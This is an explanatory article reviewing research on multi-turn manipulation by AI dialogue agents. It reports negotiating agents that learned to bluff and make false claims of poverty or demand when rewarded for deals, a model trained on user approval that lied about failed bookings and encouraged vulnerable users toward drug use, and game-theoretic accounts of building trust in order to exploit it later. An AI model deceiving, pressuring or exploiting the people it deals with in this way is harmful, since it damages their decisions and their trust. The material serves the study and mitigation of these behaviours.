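# Multi-turn manipulation by dialogue agents: early claims, testing of the counterparty, and repeated pressure

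## What is multi-turn manipulation?

Multi-turn manipulation is influence that works by deceiving someone or exploiting a weakness, and needs more than one message to succeed. Salespeople and fraudsters practised it long before chatbots existed. AI researchers began studying it when chatbots started to sell, advise and bargain, because one system can talk with many people at once and adapt its messages to each person's replies.

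In an invented example of the pattern, an AI system is selling a used bicycle for $400. It describes the bicycle and mentions that demand has been high this week, although nobody else has asked about it. The buyer offers $300. The system comes down to $390 and asks whether the buyer could collect the bicycle today, a mild nudge that does no harm to the sale if it fails. The buyer says today would be ideal because they start a new job tomorrow, and offers $340. The system now refuses, repeating that demand is high and saying it cannot go below $390.

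The seller here is a *dialogue agent*, an AI system that pursues a goal by exchanging messages. Such systems are usually built on a large language model, a program that has learned to continue text. The buyer is the agent's *counterparty*, which can be a person or another AI system. A *turn* is one message by one side, so this sale took five turns. Some researchers count a message and its reply as a single turn, which roughly halves the count.

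The seller could also have advertised the bicycle for $390 with a note saying that demand was high and there would be no discounts. This would be *single-shot persuasion*, an attempt to influence someone with one fixed message and no reply. It is the baseline for any claim about the effect of extra turns. The advertisement contains the same falsehood and refusal as the chat, but not the buyer's remark about the new job, which the agent got by asking. It also leaves no time between the claim of high demand and its use, when the buyer in the chat may have come to treat the claim as a settled fact. If buyers pay as much after reading the advertisement as after the chat, the extra turns did not increase what they paid.

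Good baselines are harder to build than this suggests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some participants chatted for at least five back-and-forth turns with a model that argued for one side of a question. The control group turned over static information cards, which the researchers had also slanted towards one side. Besides letting participants reply, the chat differed from the cards in other ways, such as having a model compose the text on the spot and requiring participants to spend time typing. A gap between the groups therefore can't be attributed to the turns alone. A better control for isolating their effect would be a single message from the same model, with the same arguments at about the same length.

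### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines *persuasion* as influence that shapes a belief or action and that the target could, at least in theory, resist, which excludes coercion. Persuasion includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the target's decision-making. *Deception* is manipulation that creates a false belief.

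Other writers use "persuasion" only for legitimate influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes it as changing minds by giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats the two as overlapping. The disagreement is mostly about labels. In either usage, *manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving the target or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving reasons the target can inspect.

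In the bicycle sale, the agent manipulates the buyer by deceiving them with a false claim about demand. If six people really had asked about the bicycle, the agent could send the same messages, but its refusal would rest on a fact that bears on the price. The agent could also leave out demand and press the buyer about how they will get to their new job tomorrow. That involves no false claim, but if the agent chose the point because an anxious buyer bargains badly, it is exploiting a weakness. The wording alone therefore does not show whether a message is manipulative. Klenk (2024) makes the same point in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* with the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation.

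Mixed cases are also common. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for the benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. An AI agent can do both in one paragraph, and a study that records only whether the person's mind changed will not separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the shaming.

### Must a manipulator intend it?

Definitions of manipulation differ most over whether it requires intent. Many philosophers think it does. On Robert Noggle's account, which Klenk examines, manipulators intend to trick their targets into violating a norm of belief, desire or emotion. This fits a human fraudster well but a language model badly, since researchers do not agree that language models have intentions.

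One response is to redefine intent so that a machine can have it, as Micah Carroll and colleagues did in 2023. El-Sayed and colleagues summarise their account as having four parts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. On this view, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) defends including intent because it separates a system that manipulates by accident from one that does so systematically. Under the test it proposes, a system aims at an outcome through an action when it had other actions available, can recognise the outcome, predicts that the action will lead to it, and benefits from it.

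The bicycle seller easily meets three of these conditions. It could have left out the mention of demand, it can register the final price, and its goal is a high price. Prediction is harder to establish. The conversation would be the same whether the agent mentioned demand in its first message in order to cite it in its last, or produced a stock sales phrase and only found a use for it four turns later, when it was already in the transcript.

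Another response is to define manipulation by its effects instead of by intent. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs by what they are "likely to" do to a person's decisions. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, counts a statement as deceptive or manipulative if it leads people away from the beliefs or choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. For deception alone, the test in *AI Deception* (2025) is whether a signal systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. These tests suit experiments because an experimenter can measure beliefs and choices. Their weakness is that somebody has to decide what the person would have believed or chosen under better conditions.

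Klenk's proposal lies between the two. Klenk calls an influence manipulative if it aims to be effective and the influencer did not choose it in order to reveal reasons. The manipulator need not want to trick anyone, only to use whatever works. Klenk's example is a website owner who lets software test several page designs and automatically adopt the most effective one. If that design traps customers, the owner has manipulated them through indifference. For AI, the criterion can apply to the function of a behaviour, without requiring a mental state.

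Training can produce the same indifference in a dialogue agent. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes an experiment in which a safety-trained model was trained further to win a thumbs-up from users. The reward rose, and in rare cases the model became manipulative towards particular users, including a man whose addiction appeared in the system's stored notes. The researchers had rewarded approval, and manipulation was one way to get it. A definition of manipulation that requires a human schemer would exclude this case.

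European law does not require intent to manipulate. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that have the "objective or effect" of materially distorting behaviour, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the draft guidelines as requiring no human intent to deceive. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reaches the same conclusion. However, the ban applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Research definitions have moved towards including intent. Akbulut and colleagues build on the 2024 framework of El-Sayed and colleagues, with several people contributing to both papers, but the newer paper says that manipulation involves "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. But they measured how often the model used manipulative cues and how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed.

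Definitions also disagree about whether manipulation must be covert, which matters for repeated pressure. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation across many turns, defines manipulation as "strategic and covert". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* argues against definitions that require concealment, using the examples of peer pressure, guilt trips and a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists hiddenness, exploited vulnerability and personal targeting as features of manipulation but does not require all of them. If covertness were essential, an agent that openly asks for the same thing six times would not be manipulating anyone, however well it worked. The encyclopedia also reports a proposal by Joel Rudinow that handles this case better. He proposes that pressure is manipulative when the influencer directs it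 at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. By that definition, an agent that asks twice is engaged in ordinary bargaining, but it becomes manipulative if it asks a sixth time because the other person is visibly tired.

### What a language model carries from turn to turn

All of this assumes that the agent can use what happened earlier. At each turn, the surrounding software gives the language model the operator's instructions, the transcript so far and the newest message. The model generates its reply from that text and keeps no other memory of the conversation. The *context window* is the most text the model can take in at once. When a conversation outgrows it, the software has to drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. A new conversation starts with no record of earlier ones unless the system keeps notes on the user and inserts them.

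Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, work out a surprising consequence. Write $H_{t-1}$ for the public conversation up to the previous round, $x_t$ for the user's new message and $y_t$ for the reply. An agent that sees only the public conversation draws its reply from a distribution that depends on nothing else:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

When this agent hosts a game of Hangman, it may choose a secret word in its hidden reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn. If two words still fit the public record and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains, the correct answer depends on which word is the secret. The public record is the same in both cases, so the agent's reply distribution is too, and the agent cannot be right in both. Baldelli and colleagues use this argument to prove that no such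 agent can guarantee both that the transcript leaves the secret undetermined and that its answers always agree with one fixed secret.

They then tested real systems by copying a conversation at a chosen point and asking each copy about a different candidate word. Ordinary chat models failed to keep to one secret, whatever their size, as did several memory systems that store and retrieve facts from past dialogue. The agent became consistent again when it was given a private notepad that it updates each turn and that the software feeds back to it.

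A manipulator needs less private memory than a Hangman host. The claim about high demand, the buyer's offers, the remark about the new job and every refusal are in the conversation, and the model receives them word for word at each turn as long as it all fits in the context window. A human buyer mostly relies on memory. If the operator's instructions include a lowest acceptable price, the model receives that each turn too. An unwritten plan, such as a decision in the first turn to mention demand now and exploit it later, is lost between turns. The agent can still reuse its own false claim without private notes, but it has to rediscover the use each time. Private notes allow it to carry out a scheme, and an investigator may find evidence of the scheme in them.

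### Three hypotheses

El-Sayed and colleagues argue that conversation might make AI persuasion more dangerous because the system can adjust its strategy to each reply and, over a long exchange, move someone in steps too small to notice. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of bargaining between language models, argues for three narrower mechanisms but does not measure them separately, so all three are hypotheses.

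Examples of the tactics in a transcript would not confirm the mechanisms. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. Each mechanism needs to be tested with a comparison whose result could contradict it.

The first is *narrative consistency*. An agent that keeps its claims consistent can make one early, when little depends on it, and later use it to justify a position that the counterparty would otherwise contest. The natural test compares the conversation with a single message that makes the same claim and insists on the same terms. A more precise test keeps the conversation and changes only the timing of the claim, so that half the buyers hear at the start that demand is high and half hear it only with the seller's refusal. If making the claim early matters, the first group should concede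 more.

The second is *probing* and *escalation*, in which the agent uses low-stakes moves and questions to learn how the counterparty reacts, then presses harder where it met less resistance. Researchers need to see whether the agent's next move depends on the last reply, and they need to measure the counterparty after each turn, such as by a rating of belief or a current best offer. An agent that follows a fixed script, mild first and harsh later, is a useful comparison. If the scripted agent does equally well, escalation may matter but probing does not.

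The last of the three, *erosion of resistance*, occurs when repeated pressure lowers the counterparty's willingness to refuse, so that a request that failed early succeeds later. It is the easiest of the three to confirm by mistake. If a buyer has a constant 10 percent chance of giving in to each request, the chance of giving in at least once in five requests is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41 percent, even though the buyer's resistance has not weakened. Erosion means that earlier pressure raises the 10 percent itself. Comparing naturally occurring long and short conversations would not show this, because people who yield easily leave early and people who get annoyed walk away. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to short or long contact, make the same final request to both groups, and count everyone who quit along the way.

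## What do bargaining agents do when they are rewarded only for the deal?

In an appendix to *EvoEmo*, Long and colleagues propose the hypotheses about narrative consistency, probing and erosion of resistance to explain why the sellers in their simulated sales bluffed and applied pressure. They argue that a language model has learned manipulative sales talk from its training text, that a reward for profit gives it a motive to use that talk, and that a long conversation gives it the opportunity. The researchers optimised the buyer's emotions, and whether the experiment supports any of these claims depends on that choice.

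### How the buyer's emotions evolved

Each simulated sale has a buyer and a seller, both language models. A third model reads the conversation and decides whether the two have reached a deal, have broken off or are still bargaining. Before each of the buyer's messages, software picks one of seven emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral) and adds a line such as "You feel [angry]" to the buyer's prompt. The buyer then writes its message to fit that emotion.

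A 7×7 table of probabilities, the *transition matrix*, governs the choice. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that emotion $j$ follows emotion $i$:

$$P_{ij} = \Pr(e_{t+1} = j \mid e_t = i)$$

The buyer starts neutral, so the first draw uses the neutral row. That row might give sadness a probability of 0.6. If the buyer turns sad, the next draw uses the sadness row. The buyer's *policy* consists of this table and a setting for how random the model's wording is.

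Long and colleagues searched for good policies with an evolutionary algorithm, which changes the policy and leaves the language models untouched. One generation goes as follows:

1. Start with 20 policies, each with its own set of emotion sequences, such as neutral, sad, sad, angry. In the first generation these are random.
2. Have a buyer bargain under each policy, and score the result.
3. Keep the top quarter of the policies. Draw parents for the others at random, with better odds for higher scores (*selection*).
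4. Cut two parents' sequences at a random point and join the start of one to the end of the other (*crossover*).
5. Replace some of the emotions with random ones (*mutation*).
6. Count how often each emotion follows each other one in the new sequences, and blend these frequencies into the old table.

The main experiments ran for five generations. The score was

$$R = \mathbf{1}_{\text{deal}} \cdot \alpha \cdot \frac{b}{1 + \log(e)}, \qquad b = \frac{p_{\text{ask}} - p_{\text{final}}}{p_{\text{ask}} - p_{\text{cost}}}$$

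where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{deal}}$ is 1 if the sale goes through and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is a constant and $e$ is the number of rounds. The savings $b$ are the discount as a share of the most the seller could give up without making a loss. With natural logarithms, six rounds divide the savings by 2.79 and ten rounds divide them by 3.30, so a buyer that takes ten rounds has to save 18 percent more to earn the same score. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the buyer told the truth.

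### What the evolved buyers gained

GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played both buyer and seller, for a total of nine pairings. Each pairing bargained over 20 scenarios from a dataset based on Craigslist classified ads, with prices from $50 to $5,000 and a limit of 30 turns. In the main pseudocode, a turn is a buyer's message and the seller's reply. The researchers compared evolved buyers with buyers that had no emotional prompt and buyers that kept one emotion throughout.

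Evolved buyers saved the most in all nine pairings and almost always closed the deal. When the buyer's emotion was fixed, GPT-5-mini sellers conceded more to anger and disgust, DeepSeek sellers conceded more to sadness and fear, and Gemini sellers hardly reacted to any emotion. Buyers with a fixed negative emotion often got better prices than buyers without an emotional prompt, but their talks broke down more often than those of buyers with a fixed positive emotion.

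Savings rose steeply over the first five iterations of the algorithm while the talks got shorter:

| Iterations | Buyer's savings | Talks ending in a deal | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 90% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 35.4% | 99% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 100% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 100% | 5.5 |

These gains may not carry over to other sellers, because Long and colleagues tested each policy against the same opponents it had evolved against, and it may have adapted to one model's quirks. They also define savings as the percentage cut from the asking price in the main text, but as $b$ in the appendix. If the seller's cost is $80, a fall from $120 to $100 is a saving of 17 percent by the first definition and 50 percent by the second. The emotional bargaining did not emerge from the reward alone, since the published buyer prompt includes instructions to start at around half the seller's price and to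 "use emotional tactics to influence seller".

### A chandelier for $100

In one published transcript, the seller asks $120 for a crystal chandelier, and the buyer has a target price of $108. With a heavy sigh, the buyer offers $60 and says that is all it can afford. The seller comes down to $105. The buyer tearfully offers $85 and says it would have to skip meals that month. The seller says it can't go below $100, and the buyer offers $92, which it says it would have to borrow from a friend.

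In the same message, the buyer's model also writes the seller's answer, a proposal to meet at $96, and accepts it with thanks. The real seller replies that it accepts the buyer's "offer of $100". The buyer had never offered $100, and its last bid was $96, but it thanks the seller and agrees to pay $100.

The buyer's claim of poverty was false, since it had a target of $108 all along. But the exchange is a poor example of narrative consistency, because each new bid contradicts what the buyer has just said it can afford. The seller never objects. The exchange doesn't look like erosion of resistance either, because the seller gave up $15 after the first plea, $5 after the second and nothing after the third. The last $4 of the price came from confusion about who had offered what.

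In a similar sale of a used SUV, the buyer agent says it has only $2,000 left after medical bills, then pays $2,500.

In the transcript that comes closest to erosion, the seller lists a three-bedroom rental house at $4,000 and repeats that price in every message. The buyer goes from $2,000 to a supposed maximum of $3,908 and then to the full $4,000, far above its target of $2,800. But a buyer model with a strong tendency to close deals would produce the same transcript even if the repetition had no effect.

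The transcripts also give reason to doubt the count of rounds as a measure of bargaining speed. In a second chandelier sale, the two sides settle on $108 by the sixth message and then exchange 19 more about payment and pickup. The model that checked for agreement had instructions to accept a deal only when both sides named the same price and used explicit words such as "deal" or "agree". Some of the fall in rounds could therefore come from buyers confirming the price more clearly rather than bargaining faster.

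### Testing the explanation

Some sellers threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and some made false claims about demand or the product's condition. They more likely got these tactics from their prompt, which told them to sell at the highest possible price and promised a commission of 10 percent of the profit, than from EvoEmo's optimisation, where Long and colleagues write that they learned them. EvoEmo optimised only the buyers. The sellers were unmodified models, and the score went up when they sold for less. The main text says that sellers received no emotional prompts, but the published seller prompt has a slot for an emotion, and in the chandelier negotiation the seller and the buyer both sigh heavily.

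The evolved part of the buyer also doesn't probe the seller. The buyer's next emotion depends only on its current one, so the table gives the same odds whether the seller has just conceded $15 or refused outright. The language model that writes the messages can respond to the seller's replies, but it could do that before the evolution.

The paper does not directly test the value of long contact, because no condition compares a conversation with a single offer, changes the timing of a claim, or varies the amount of pressure before the same final request. Savings more than tripled across iterations while rounds fell by over a third, but this doesn't show that long talks are unhelpful. The score penalises them, so evolution would have favoured short talks even if long ones got better prices. In another test, longer talks went with higher savings. Buyers whose emotions changed most randomly saved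 41.5 percent over 10.3 rounds, while those with the most rigid emotions saved 18.1 percent over 7.1, but varied emotions could have caused both the higher savings and the longer talks.

### Training on profit alone

The appendix's claim about motive has better support than its claims about turns. In 2017, before large language models, negotiation bots learned to feign interest in items they did not want. In 2026, several groups tested the claim by training the seller or buyer model on the outcome of the deal.

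In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of models bargain for up to six rounds over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each side had a *reservation price*, the worst price it would accept. In every round, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, the sale closed midway between the two prices. Another model graded honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness, with 2 for withholding information without lying.

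Untrained models already misled each other. When one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own, the informed side's average honesty score was between 1.0 and 1.3 for all five models. The informed side still got the smaller share of the gains, because it conceded towards the ambitious opening price of its less informed counterparty.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward equal to its share of the gains, or zero if there was no deal. The reward included no term for deception. Two training algorithms gave similar results. A trained seller raised the price by 35 or 47 percent of the gap between the two reservation prices, and its honesty fell by up to 0.72 points. In the 47 percent case, the average price was above the buyer's reservation price, so the buyer lost money on average. Trained buyers pushed prices down by about as much and also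 became less honest.

The extra profit does not seem to have come from more persuasive messages. Miceli-Barone and colleagues publish an example from a model they trained to play both roles. The model writes nearly identical bland pleasantries before and after training, but after training its offers go past the other side's reservation price. The change in its offers can be explained without an early false claim or repeated persuasion.

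Unlike EvoEmo, a second experiment did not penalize long talks. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a buyer's reward was its savings divided by the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. The buyer received no reward if the talks failed and was penalized if it offered more than its budget. Each negotiation allowed six rounds, with one message per side in each round.

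The buyer first learned to make very low opening offers. After about 12 training steps, they were so low that sellers kept refusing, and it closed fewer deals until it raised its offers a little. From about the 30th step it lowered them again, but still closed around 90 percent of the deals that could benefit both sides. On new products, it captured 84 percent of the available savings in completed deals, compared with 24 percent before training and 44 percent for GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model.

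In one transcript, the trained buyer has $56 to spend on a bottle of cologne. It opens at $10, noting privately that this will test the seller's flexibility, and then offers $25. Its third offer is $30, and it says that it "can go no higher", although it wrote in its private notes for that message that $35 would be within budget. The seller accepts. The seller, whose cost was $23.24, had also been bluffing, without any training, when it said it couldn't go below $30.

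Liu and colleagues write that conversations grew longer late in training because the buyer was talking sellers down over more turns. But their appendix shows that when a deal could benefit both sides, conversations were longest around the 20th training step, when the buyer was closing the fewest deals, and later became shorter. Conversations stayed long when the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's budget. The researchers credit the late gains to persuasion, but they did not test the buyer's offers without its words, so low bids and slow concessions may account for much of the result.

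Extra turns have a different use when an agent can choose among counterparties. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu (2026) trained a seller that had to divide a limited number of turns among several buyers, again on economic outcomes alone. The seller learned to probe buyers to find the more profitable ones. It didn't need to wear down a buyer who resisted, because it could move on to another.

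Pressure to win can increase deception even if nobody retrains the model. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bid for a client's contract, then let each agent review the session and rewrite its own strategy. With no instruction for or against lying, all six models won more often after the rewrite and put deceptive claims in a larger share of their messages. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent, and its share of deceptive messages rose from 64 to 78 percent. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rivals cannot displace once it is common, but a single rewrite is not enough to establish that. Agents steered towards honesty could also win, though their strategies worked less well on new contracts.

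The same experiment offers a rare comparison between single proposals and conversations of several turns. Before any rewriting, agents that submitted a single proposal averaged 3.0 to 3.6 deceptive claims per session, depending on the model. In conversations of several turns, where rivals could challenge each other's claims, they averaged 2.9 to 3.7. The incentive to win produced about the same amount of deception in both settings.

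### Training on approval

Earlier research had found manipulation in very short conversations. The thumbs-up experiment that Carroll described comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which used simulated users and a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Users tended to give bad feedback when they heard that a booking had failed, so the model learned to tell them it had succeeded. When the researchers removed training conversations that another model judged harmful, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

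In chats that resembled therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user would reward it. It did this even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, and it behaved properly with the rest. Each chat opened with background on the user that included enough clues to identify the vulnerable ones, so the model did not have to probe for them.

These conversations lasted one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make long-range manipulation more effective. That prediction is plausible, but their results show only that a model can learn to manipulate people without a long conversation or an instruction to deceive.

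### Adding a penalty for deception

If rewarding only the outcome encourages deception, penalising deception should reduce it. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a seller who wants a buyer to come and view a house. They scored deception by how far the whole conversation moved the buyer's beliefs about the house away from the truth. The best model trained with a deception penalty scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model.

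Its score for the sales task was 0.40, against 0.53, a drop of about a quarter that Abdulhai and colleagues describe as no significant sacrifice. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations cut deception less, to 0.25, and left the task score almost unchanged at 0.52. *When Agents Collude* (2026) found that training against deception reduced persistent deception whether the agent's instructions were ethical, neutral, profit-seeking or ruthless.

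When the researchers trained the seller in the house-viewing experiment on task success alone, its deception score hardly changed, going from 0.42 to 0.44. But its task score fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so the training had failed to make it a better seller. The result therefore may not contradict the other studies, in which the bargaining models that became less honest had all learned to get better deals.

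## Why should extra turns help a manipulator at all?

The bargaining studies that trained agents on profit do not show whether the extra turns had any effect. Game theory gives several reasons why extra turns might help, and a limit on how much they can help. Each reason depends on an assumption about the counterparty, which is easiest to see in small numerical examples.

### Adapting to replies

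Suppose a seller has many identical bicycles. Half the buyers have a reservation price of $400 and half have one of $300, but the seller cannot tell them apart. The buyers are naive, meaning they accept any price up to their reservation price without considering what the seller will do next. Advertising the bicycles at $400 sells to half the buyers and brings in an average of $200 per buyer. At $300 everybody buys, so $300 is the better single price. In a chat, the seller can ask for $400 and come down to $300 after a refusal, which brings in an average of $350 per buyer.

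That takes a second message but no skill, because the seller uses the same script with everyone. Reading the replies becomes useful when refusals are costly. If 20 percent of the buyers who refuse a price leave at once, the script brings in

$$0.5 \times 400 + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 300 = 320$$

A more attentive seller first asks whether the buyer needs the bicycle this week. Suppose 80 percent of the $400 buyers say yes, but only 20 percent of the $300 buyers do. After a yes, the seller follows the script and takes in $368 on average. After a no, it asks for $300 straight away. Half the buyers give each answer, so the average is $334, and the harmless question earns the seller an extra $14 per buyer.

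If the answers had nothing to do with what buyers would pay, the seller could ignore them and go back to the script. This is the general argument for adaptation. Let $F$ be the set of fixed scripts, $A$ the set of all strategies, including those that respond to replies, and $V(\sigma)$ the average result of strategy $\sigma$. Every script also belongs to $A$, so

$$\max_{\sigma \in A} V(\sigma) \ge \max_{\sigma \in F} V(\sigma)$$

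The inequality compares the best strategies, but a real agent may not find the best one. A seller that mistook eager buyers for reluctant ones, and the reverse, would quote $300 to the eager buyers and start at $400 with the rest, for an average of $286. The better-informed models in *Used Car Salesbots?* made a mistake of this kind when they conceded towards their opponents' ambitious opening prices.

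The argument also assumes that buyers behave the same way whether or not the seller adapts. Suppose buyers learn that this seller always comes down to $300. The $400 buyers will then refuse the first price too, and the seller will take in $300 per buyer at best, the same as from the advertisement. If 80 percent of buyers had a reservation price of $400, the chat would do worse than an advertisement at that price, which would bring in $320 per buyer.

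Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, work out when a counterparty will hide its weakness like this. Party A offers party B one of two cabinet seats and can make one more offer if B refuses. If the talks fail, B takes an alternative that is worth as much to it as one of the seats. A thinks it equally likely that this is the lesser seat or the better one.

In this example, the lesser seat is worth 3 and the better seat is worth 4. A tough B, whose alternative is worth 4, never takes the lesser seat, so A will offer the better seat after a refusal. A weak B can therefore refuse the lesser seat to pass for a tough one. If B values a seat in the next round at 90 percent of a seat now, a weak B gets 3.6 by waiting and 3 by accepting. It would wait, so A offers the better seat immediately and gains nothing from having a second round.

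If B values the later seat at only 70 percent, waiting is worth 2.8 and a weak B takes the lesser seat. Even then, the chance to make a second offer raises A's average result only from 3 to 3.05, because A also loses from the delay when B turns out to be tough. Probing like this works well against people who are in a hurry or do not realise that their answers affect what they are offered next.

### Asking again

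An agent can also gain from extra turns without learning anything from them, by repeating its request. If each request has a 10 percent chance of success regardless of earlier refusals, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent.

This assumes that the person stays for all ten requests. Now suppose that each refusal carries a 20 percent chance that the person walks away. To succeed on request number $k$, the agent needs the person to have refused and stayed $k-1$ times, with a probability of $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ each time, and then to say yes:

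$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} 0.72^{k-1} \times 0.1 = 0.1 \times \frac{1 - 0.72^{10}}{1 - 0.72} \approx 0.34$$

By the end, about 62 percent of people have left.

People also differ from one another. Suppose that nobody leaves, but half the people never give in and the other half have a 20 percent chance of giving in each time. The first request still succeeds 10 percent of the time overall, but ten requests succeed with probability

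$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.8^{10}) \approx 0.45$$

| Requests | Everyone alike, nobody leaves | 20% leave after each refusal | Half never give in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 34% | 45% |
| No limit | 100% | 36% | 50% |

In all three columns persistence pays without any erosion.

The walk-away column also shows why asking again can be a mistake. Suppose a buyer would pay $300 now, but the agent asks once more for $400, planning to accept $300 if the buyer refuses and keeps talking. With a 10 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance that a refusal ends the talks, the attempt brings in $0.1 \times 400 + 0.72 \times 300 = 256$ dollars on average, or $44 less than settling at once. At these odds, the larger deal must be worth more than 2.8 times the smaller one to justify another attempt. A spammer with no smaller deal to lose has much more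 reason to persist.

To look for erosion, a researcher might track what share of the people still refusing give in to each new request. In the mixed group, this share falls from 10 percent at the first request to 2.4 percent at the tenth. Nobody has changed, but the persuadable people say yes and drop out, which makes it look as if the pressure hardens people.

The same sorting can hide erosion of resistance. Suppose 10 percent of the people still refusing give in at each of five requests. If everyone is alike, resistance has not changed. But if half the people never give in, only 24 percent of those still refusing at the fifth request are persuadable. To keep the overall rate at 10 percent, their chance of giving in must have more than doubled, from 20 to 42 percent.

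Randomly assigning people to short or long contact does not solve this by itself. Suppose a researcher makes one request to one mixed group and ten to another, and the repetition erodes no one's resistance. The yes rate at the last request will be 10 percent in the short group and 2.4 percent in the long group, so the short group will look less resistant. If the researcher instead counts everyone who ever said yes, the figures will be 10 percent and 45 percent, and the long group will look less resistant.

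In a cleaner experiment, nobody can say yes early. One group gets nine messages of pressure with no request for a decision, the other gets nine messages of neutral chat, and both then receive the same request once. If people who leave early count as refusals, any difference in how often the two groups agree comes from the pressure itself.

### Building trust

Longer contact also gives people time to judge whom they are dealing with. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person with uncertain motives. People can show they are reliable only through their actions, so they become credible by repeatedly providing accurate information or useful services. This gives honest people a reason to stay honest, but it also lets a hidden enemy build trust and exploit it later.

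An adviser might give a client five tips about $10 decisions and then one about a $1,000 decision. The client learns after each decision whether the tip was true. An enemy gains whatever the client loses, while a friendly adviser always tells the truth, so a single false tip exposes the enemy. An enemy who lies on the first tip gains $10 but loses the chance to gain $1,000, and so does better by telling the truth five times and lying on the sixth tip.

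The client starts out thinking that 40 percent of advisers are friends. A naive client might assume that enemies lie half the time, whatever the stakes. After five true tips, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives this client a probability of

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5^5} \approx 0.96$$

that the adviser is a friend. But if every enemy waits for the large decision, friends and enemies give identical advice until then, and the five true tips carry no information. The correct probability is still 40 percent. The client's arithmetic is fine, but their idea of how an enemy behaves is wrong.

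A client who understood all this would ignore the sixth tip, so the enemy would have no reason to wait for it. Salonen and Wiberg show how such a contest can reach a stable outcome when both sides reason perfectly. In each of five periods, a board fills a post with either a safe candidate or an able one. The safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board, while the able one is worth 1 when following the board's preferred policy and 0 otherwise. The board thinks there is a one-third chance that the able candidate shares its preferences. A candidate who doesn't share them prefers another policy but also wants the post.

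For a single period, the board would choose the safe candidate. Over five periods, it appoints the able one in the first four. A disloyal candidate behaves well for three periods and then defects half the time in the fourth. If the candidate behaves well in the fourth period, the board's trust rises to

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 2/3 \times 1/2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The board is now indifferent, and it reappoints the able candidate half the time. In the last period a disloyal candidate always defects.

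The three periods of good behaviour do not raise the board's trust, because a disloyal candidate would have behaved the same way. Trust rises only after the fourth period, when a disloyal candidate might have defected and this one did not. Pretending doubles the disloyal candidate's total payoff, from 5 to 10. But the board also benefits from its uncertainty. It expects about 4.2 over the five periods, against 2.5 from the safe candidate, because a disloyal candidate has to do good work while pretending. Long contact with a manipulator can therefore benefit a counterparty who knows when to stop trusting.

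In these examples a single lie ends the game. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to information that is sometimes wrong. Because honest advisers also make mistakes in this model, a manipulator can deceive the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

Suppose friends are right 80 percent of the time, enemies are right 60 percent of the time, and the client starts out 60 percent sure of having a friend. A false tip lowers that confidence to 43 percent, and a true one afterwards raises it to 50. When users know that an AI system is unreliable, its lies likewise look like errors.

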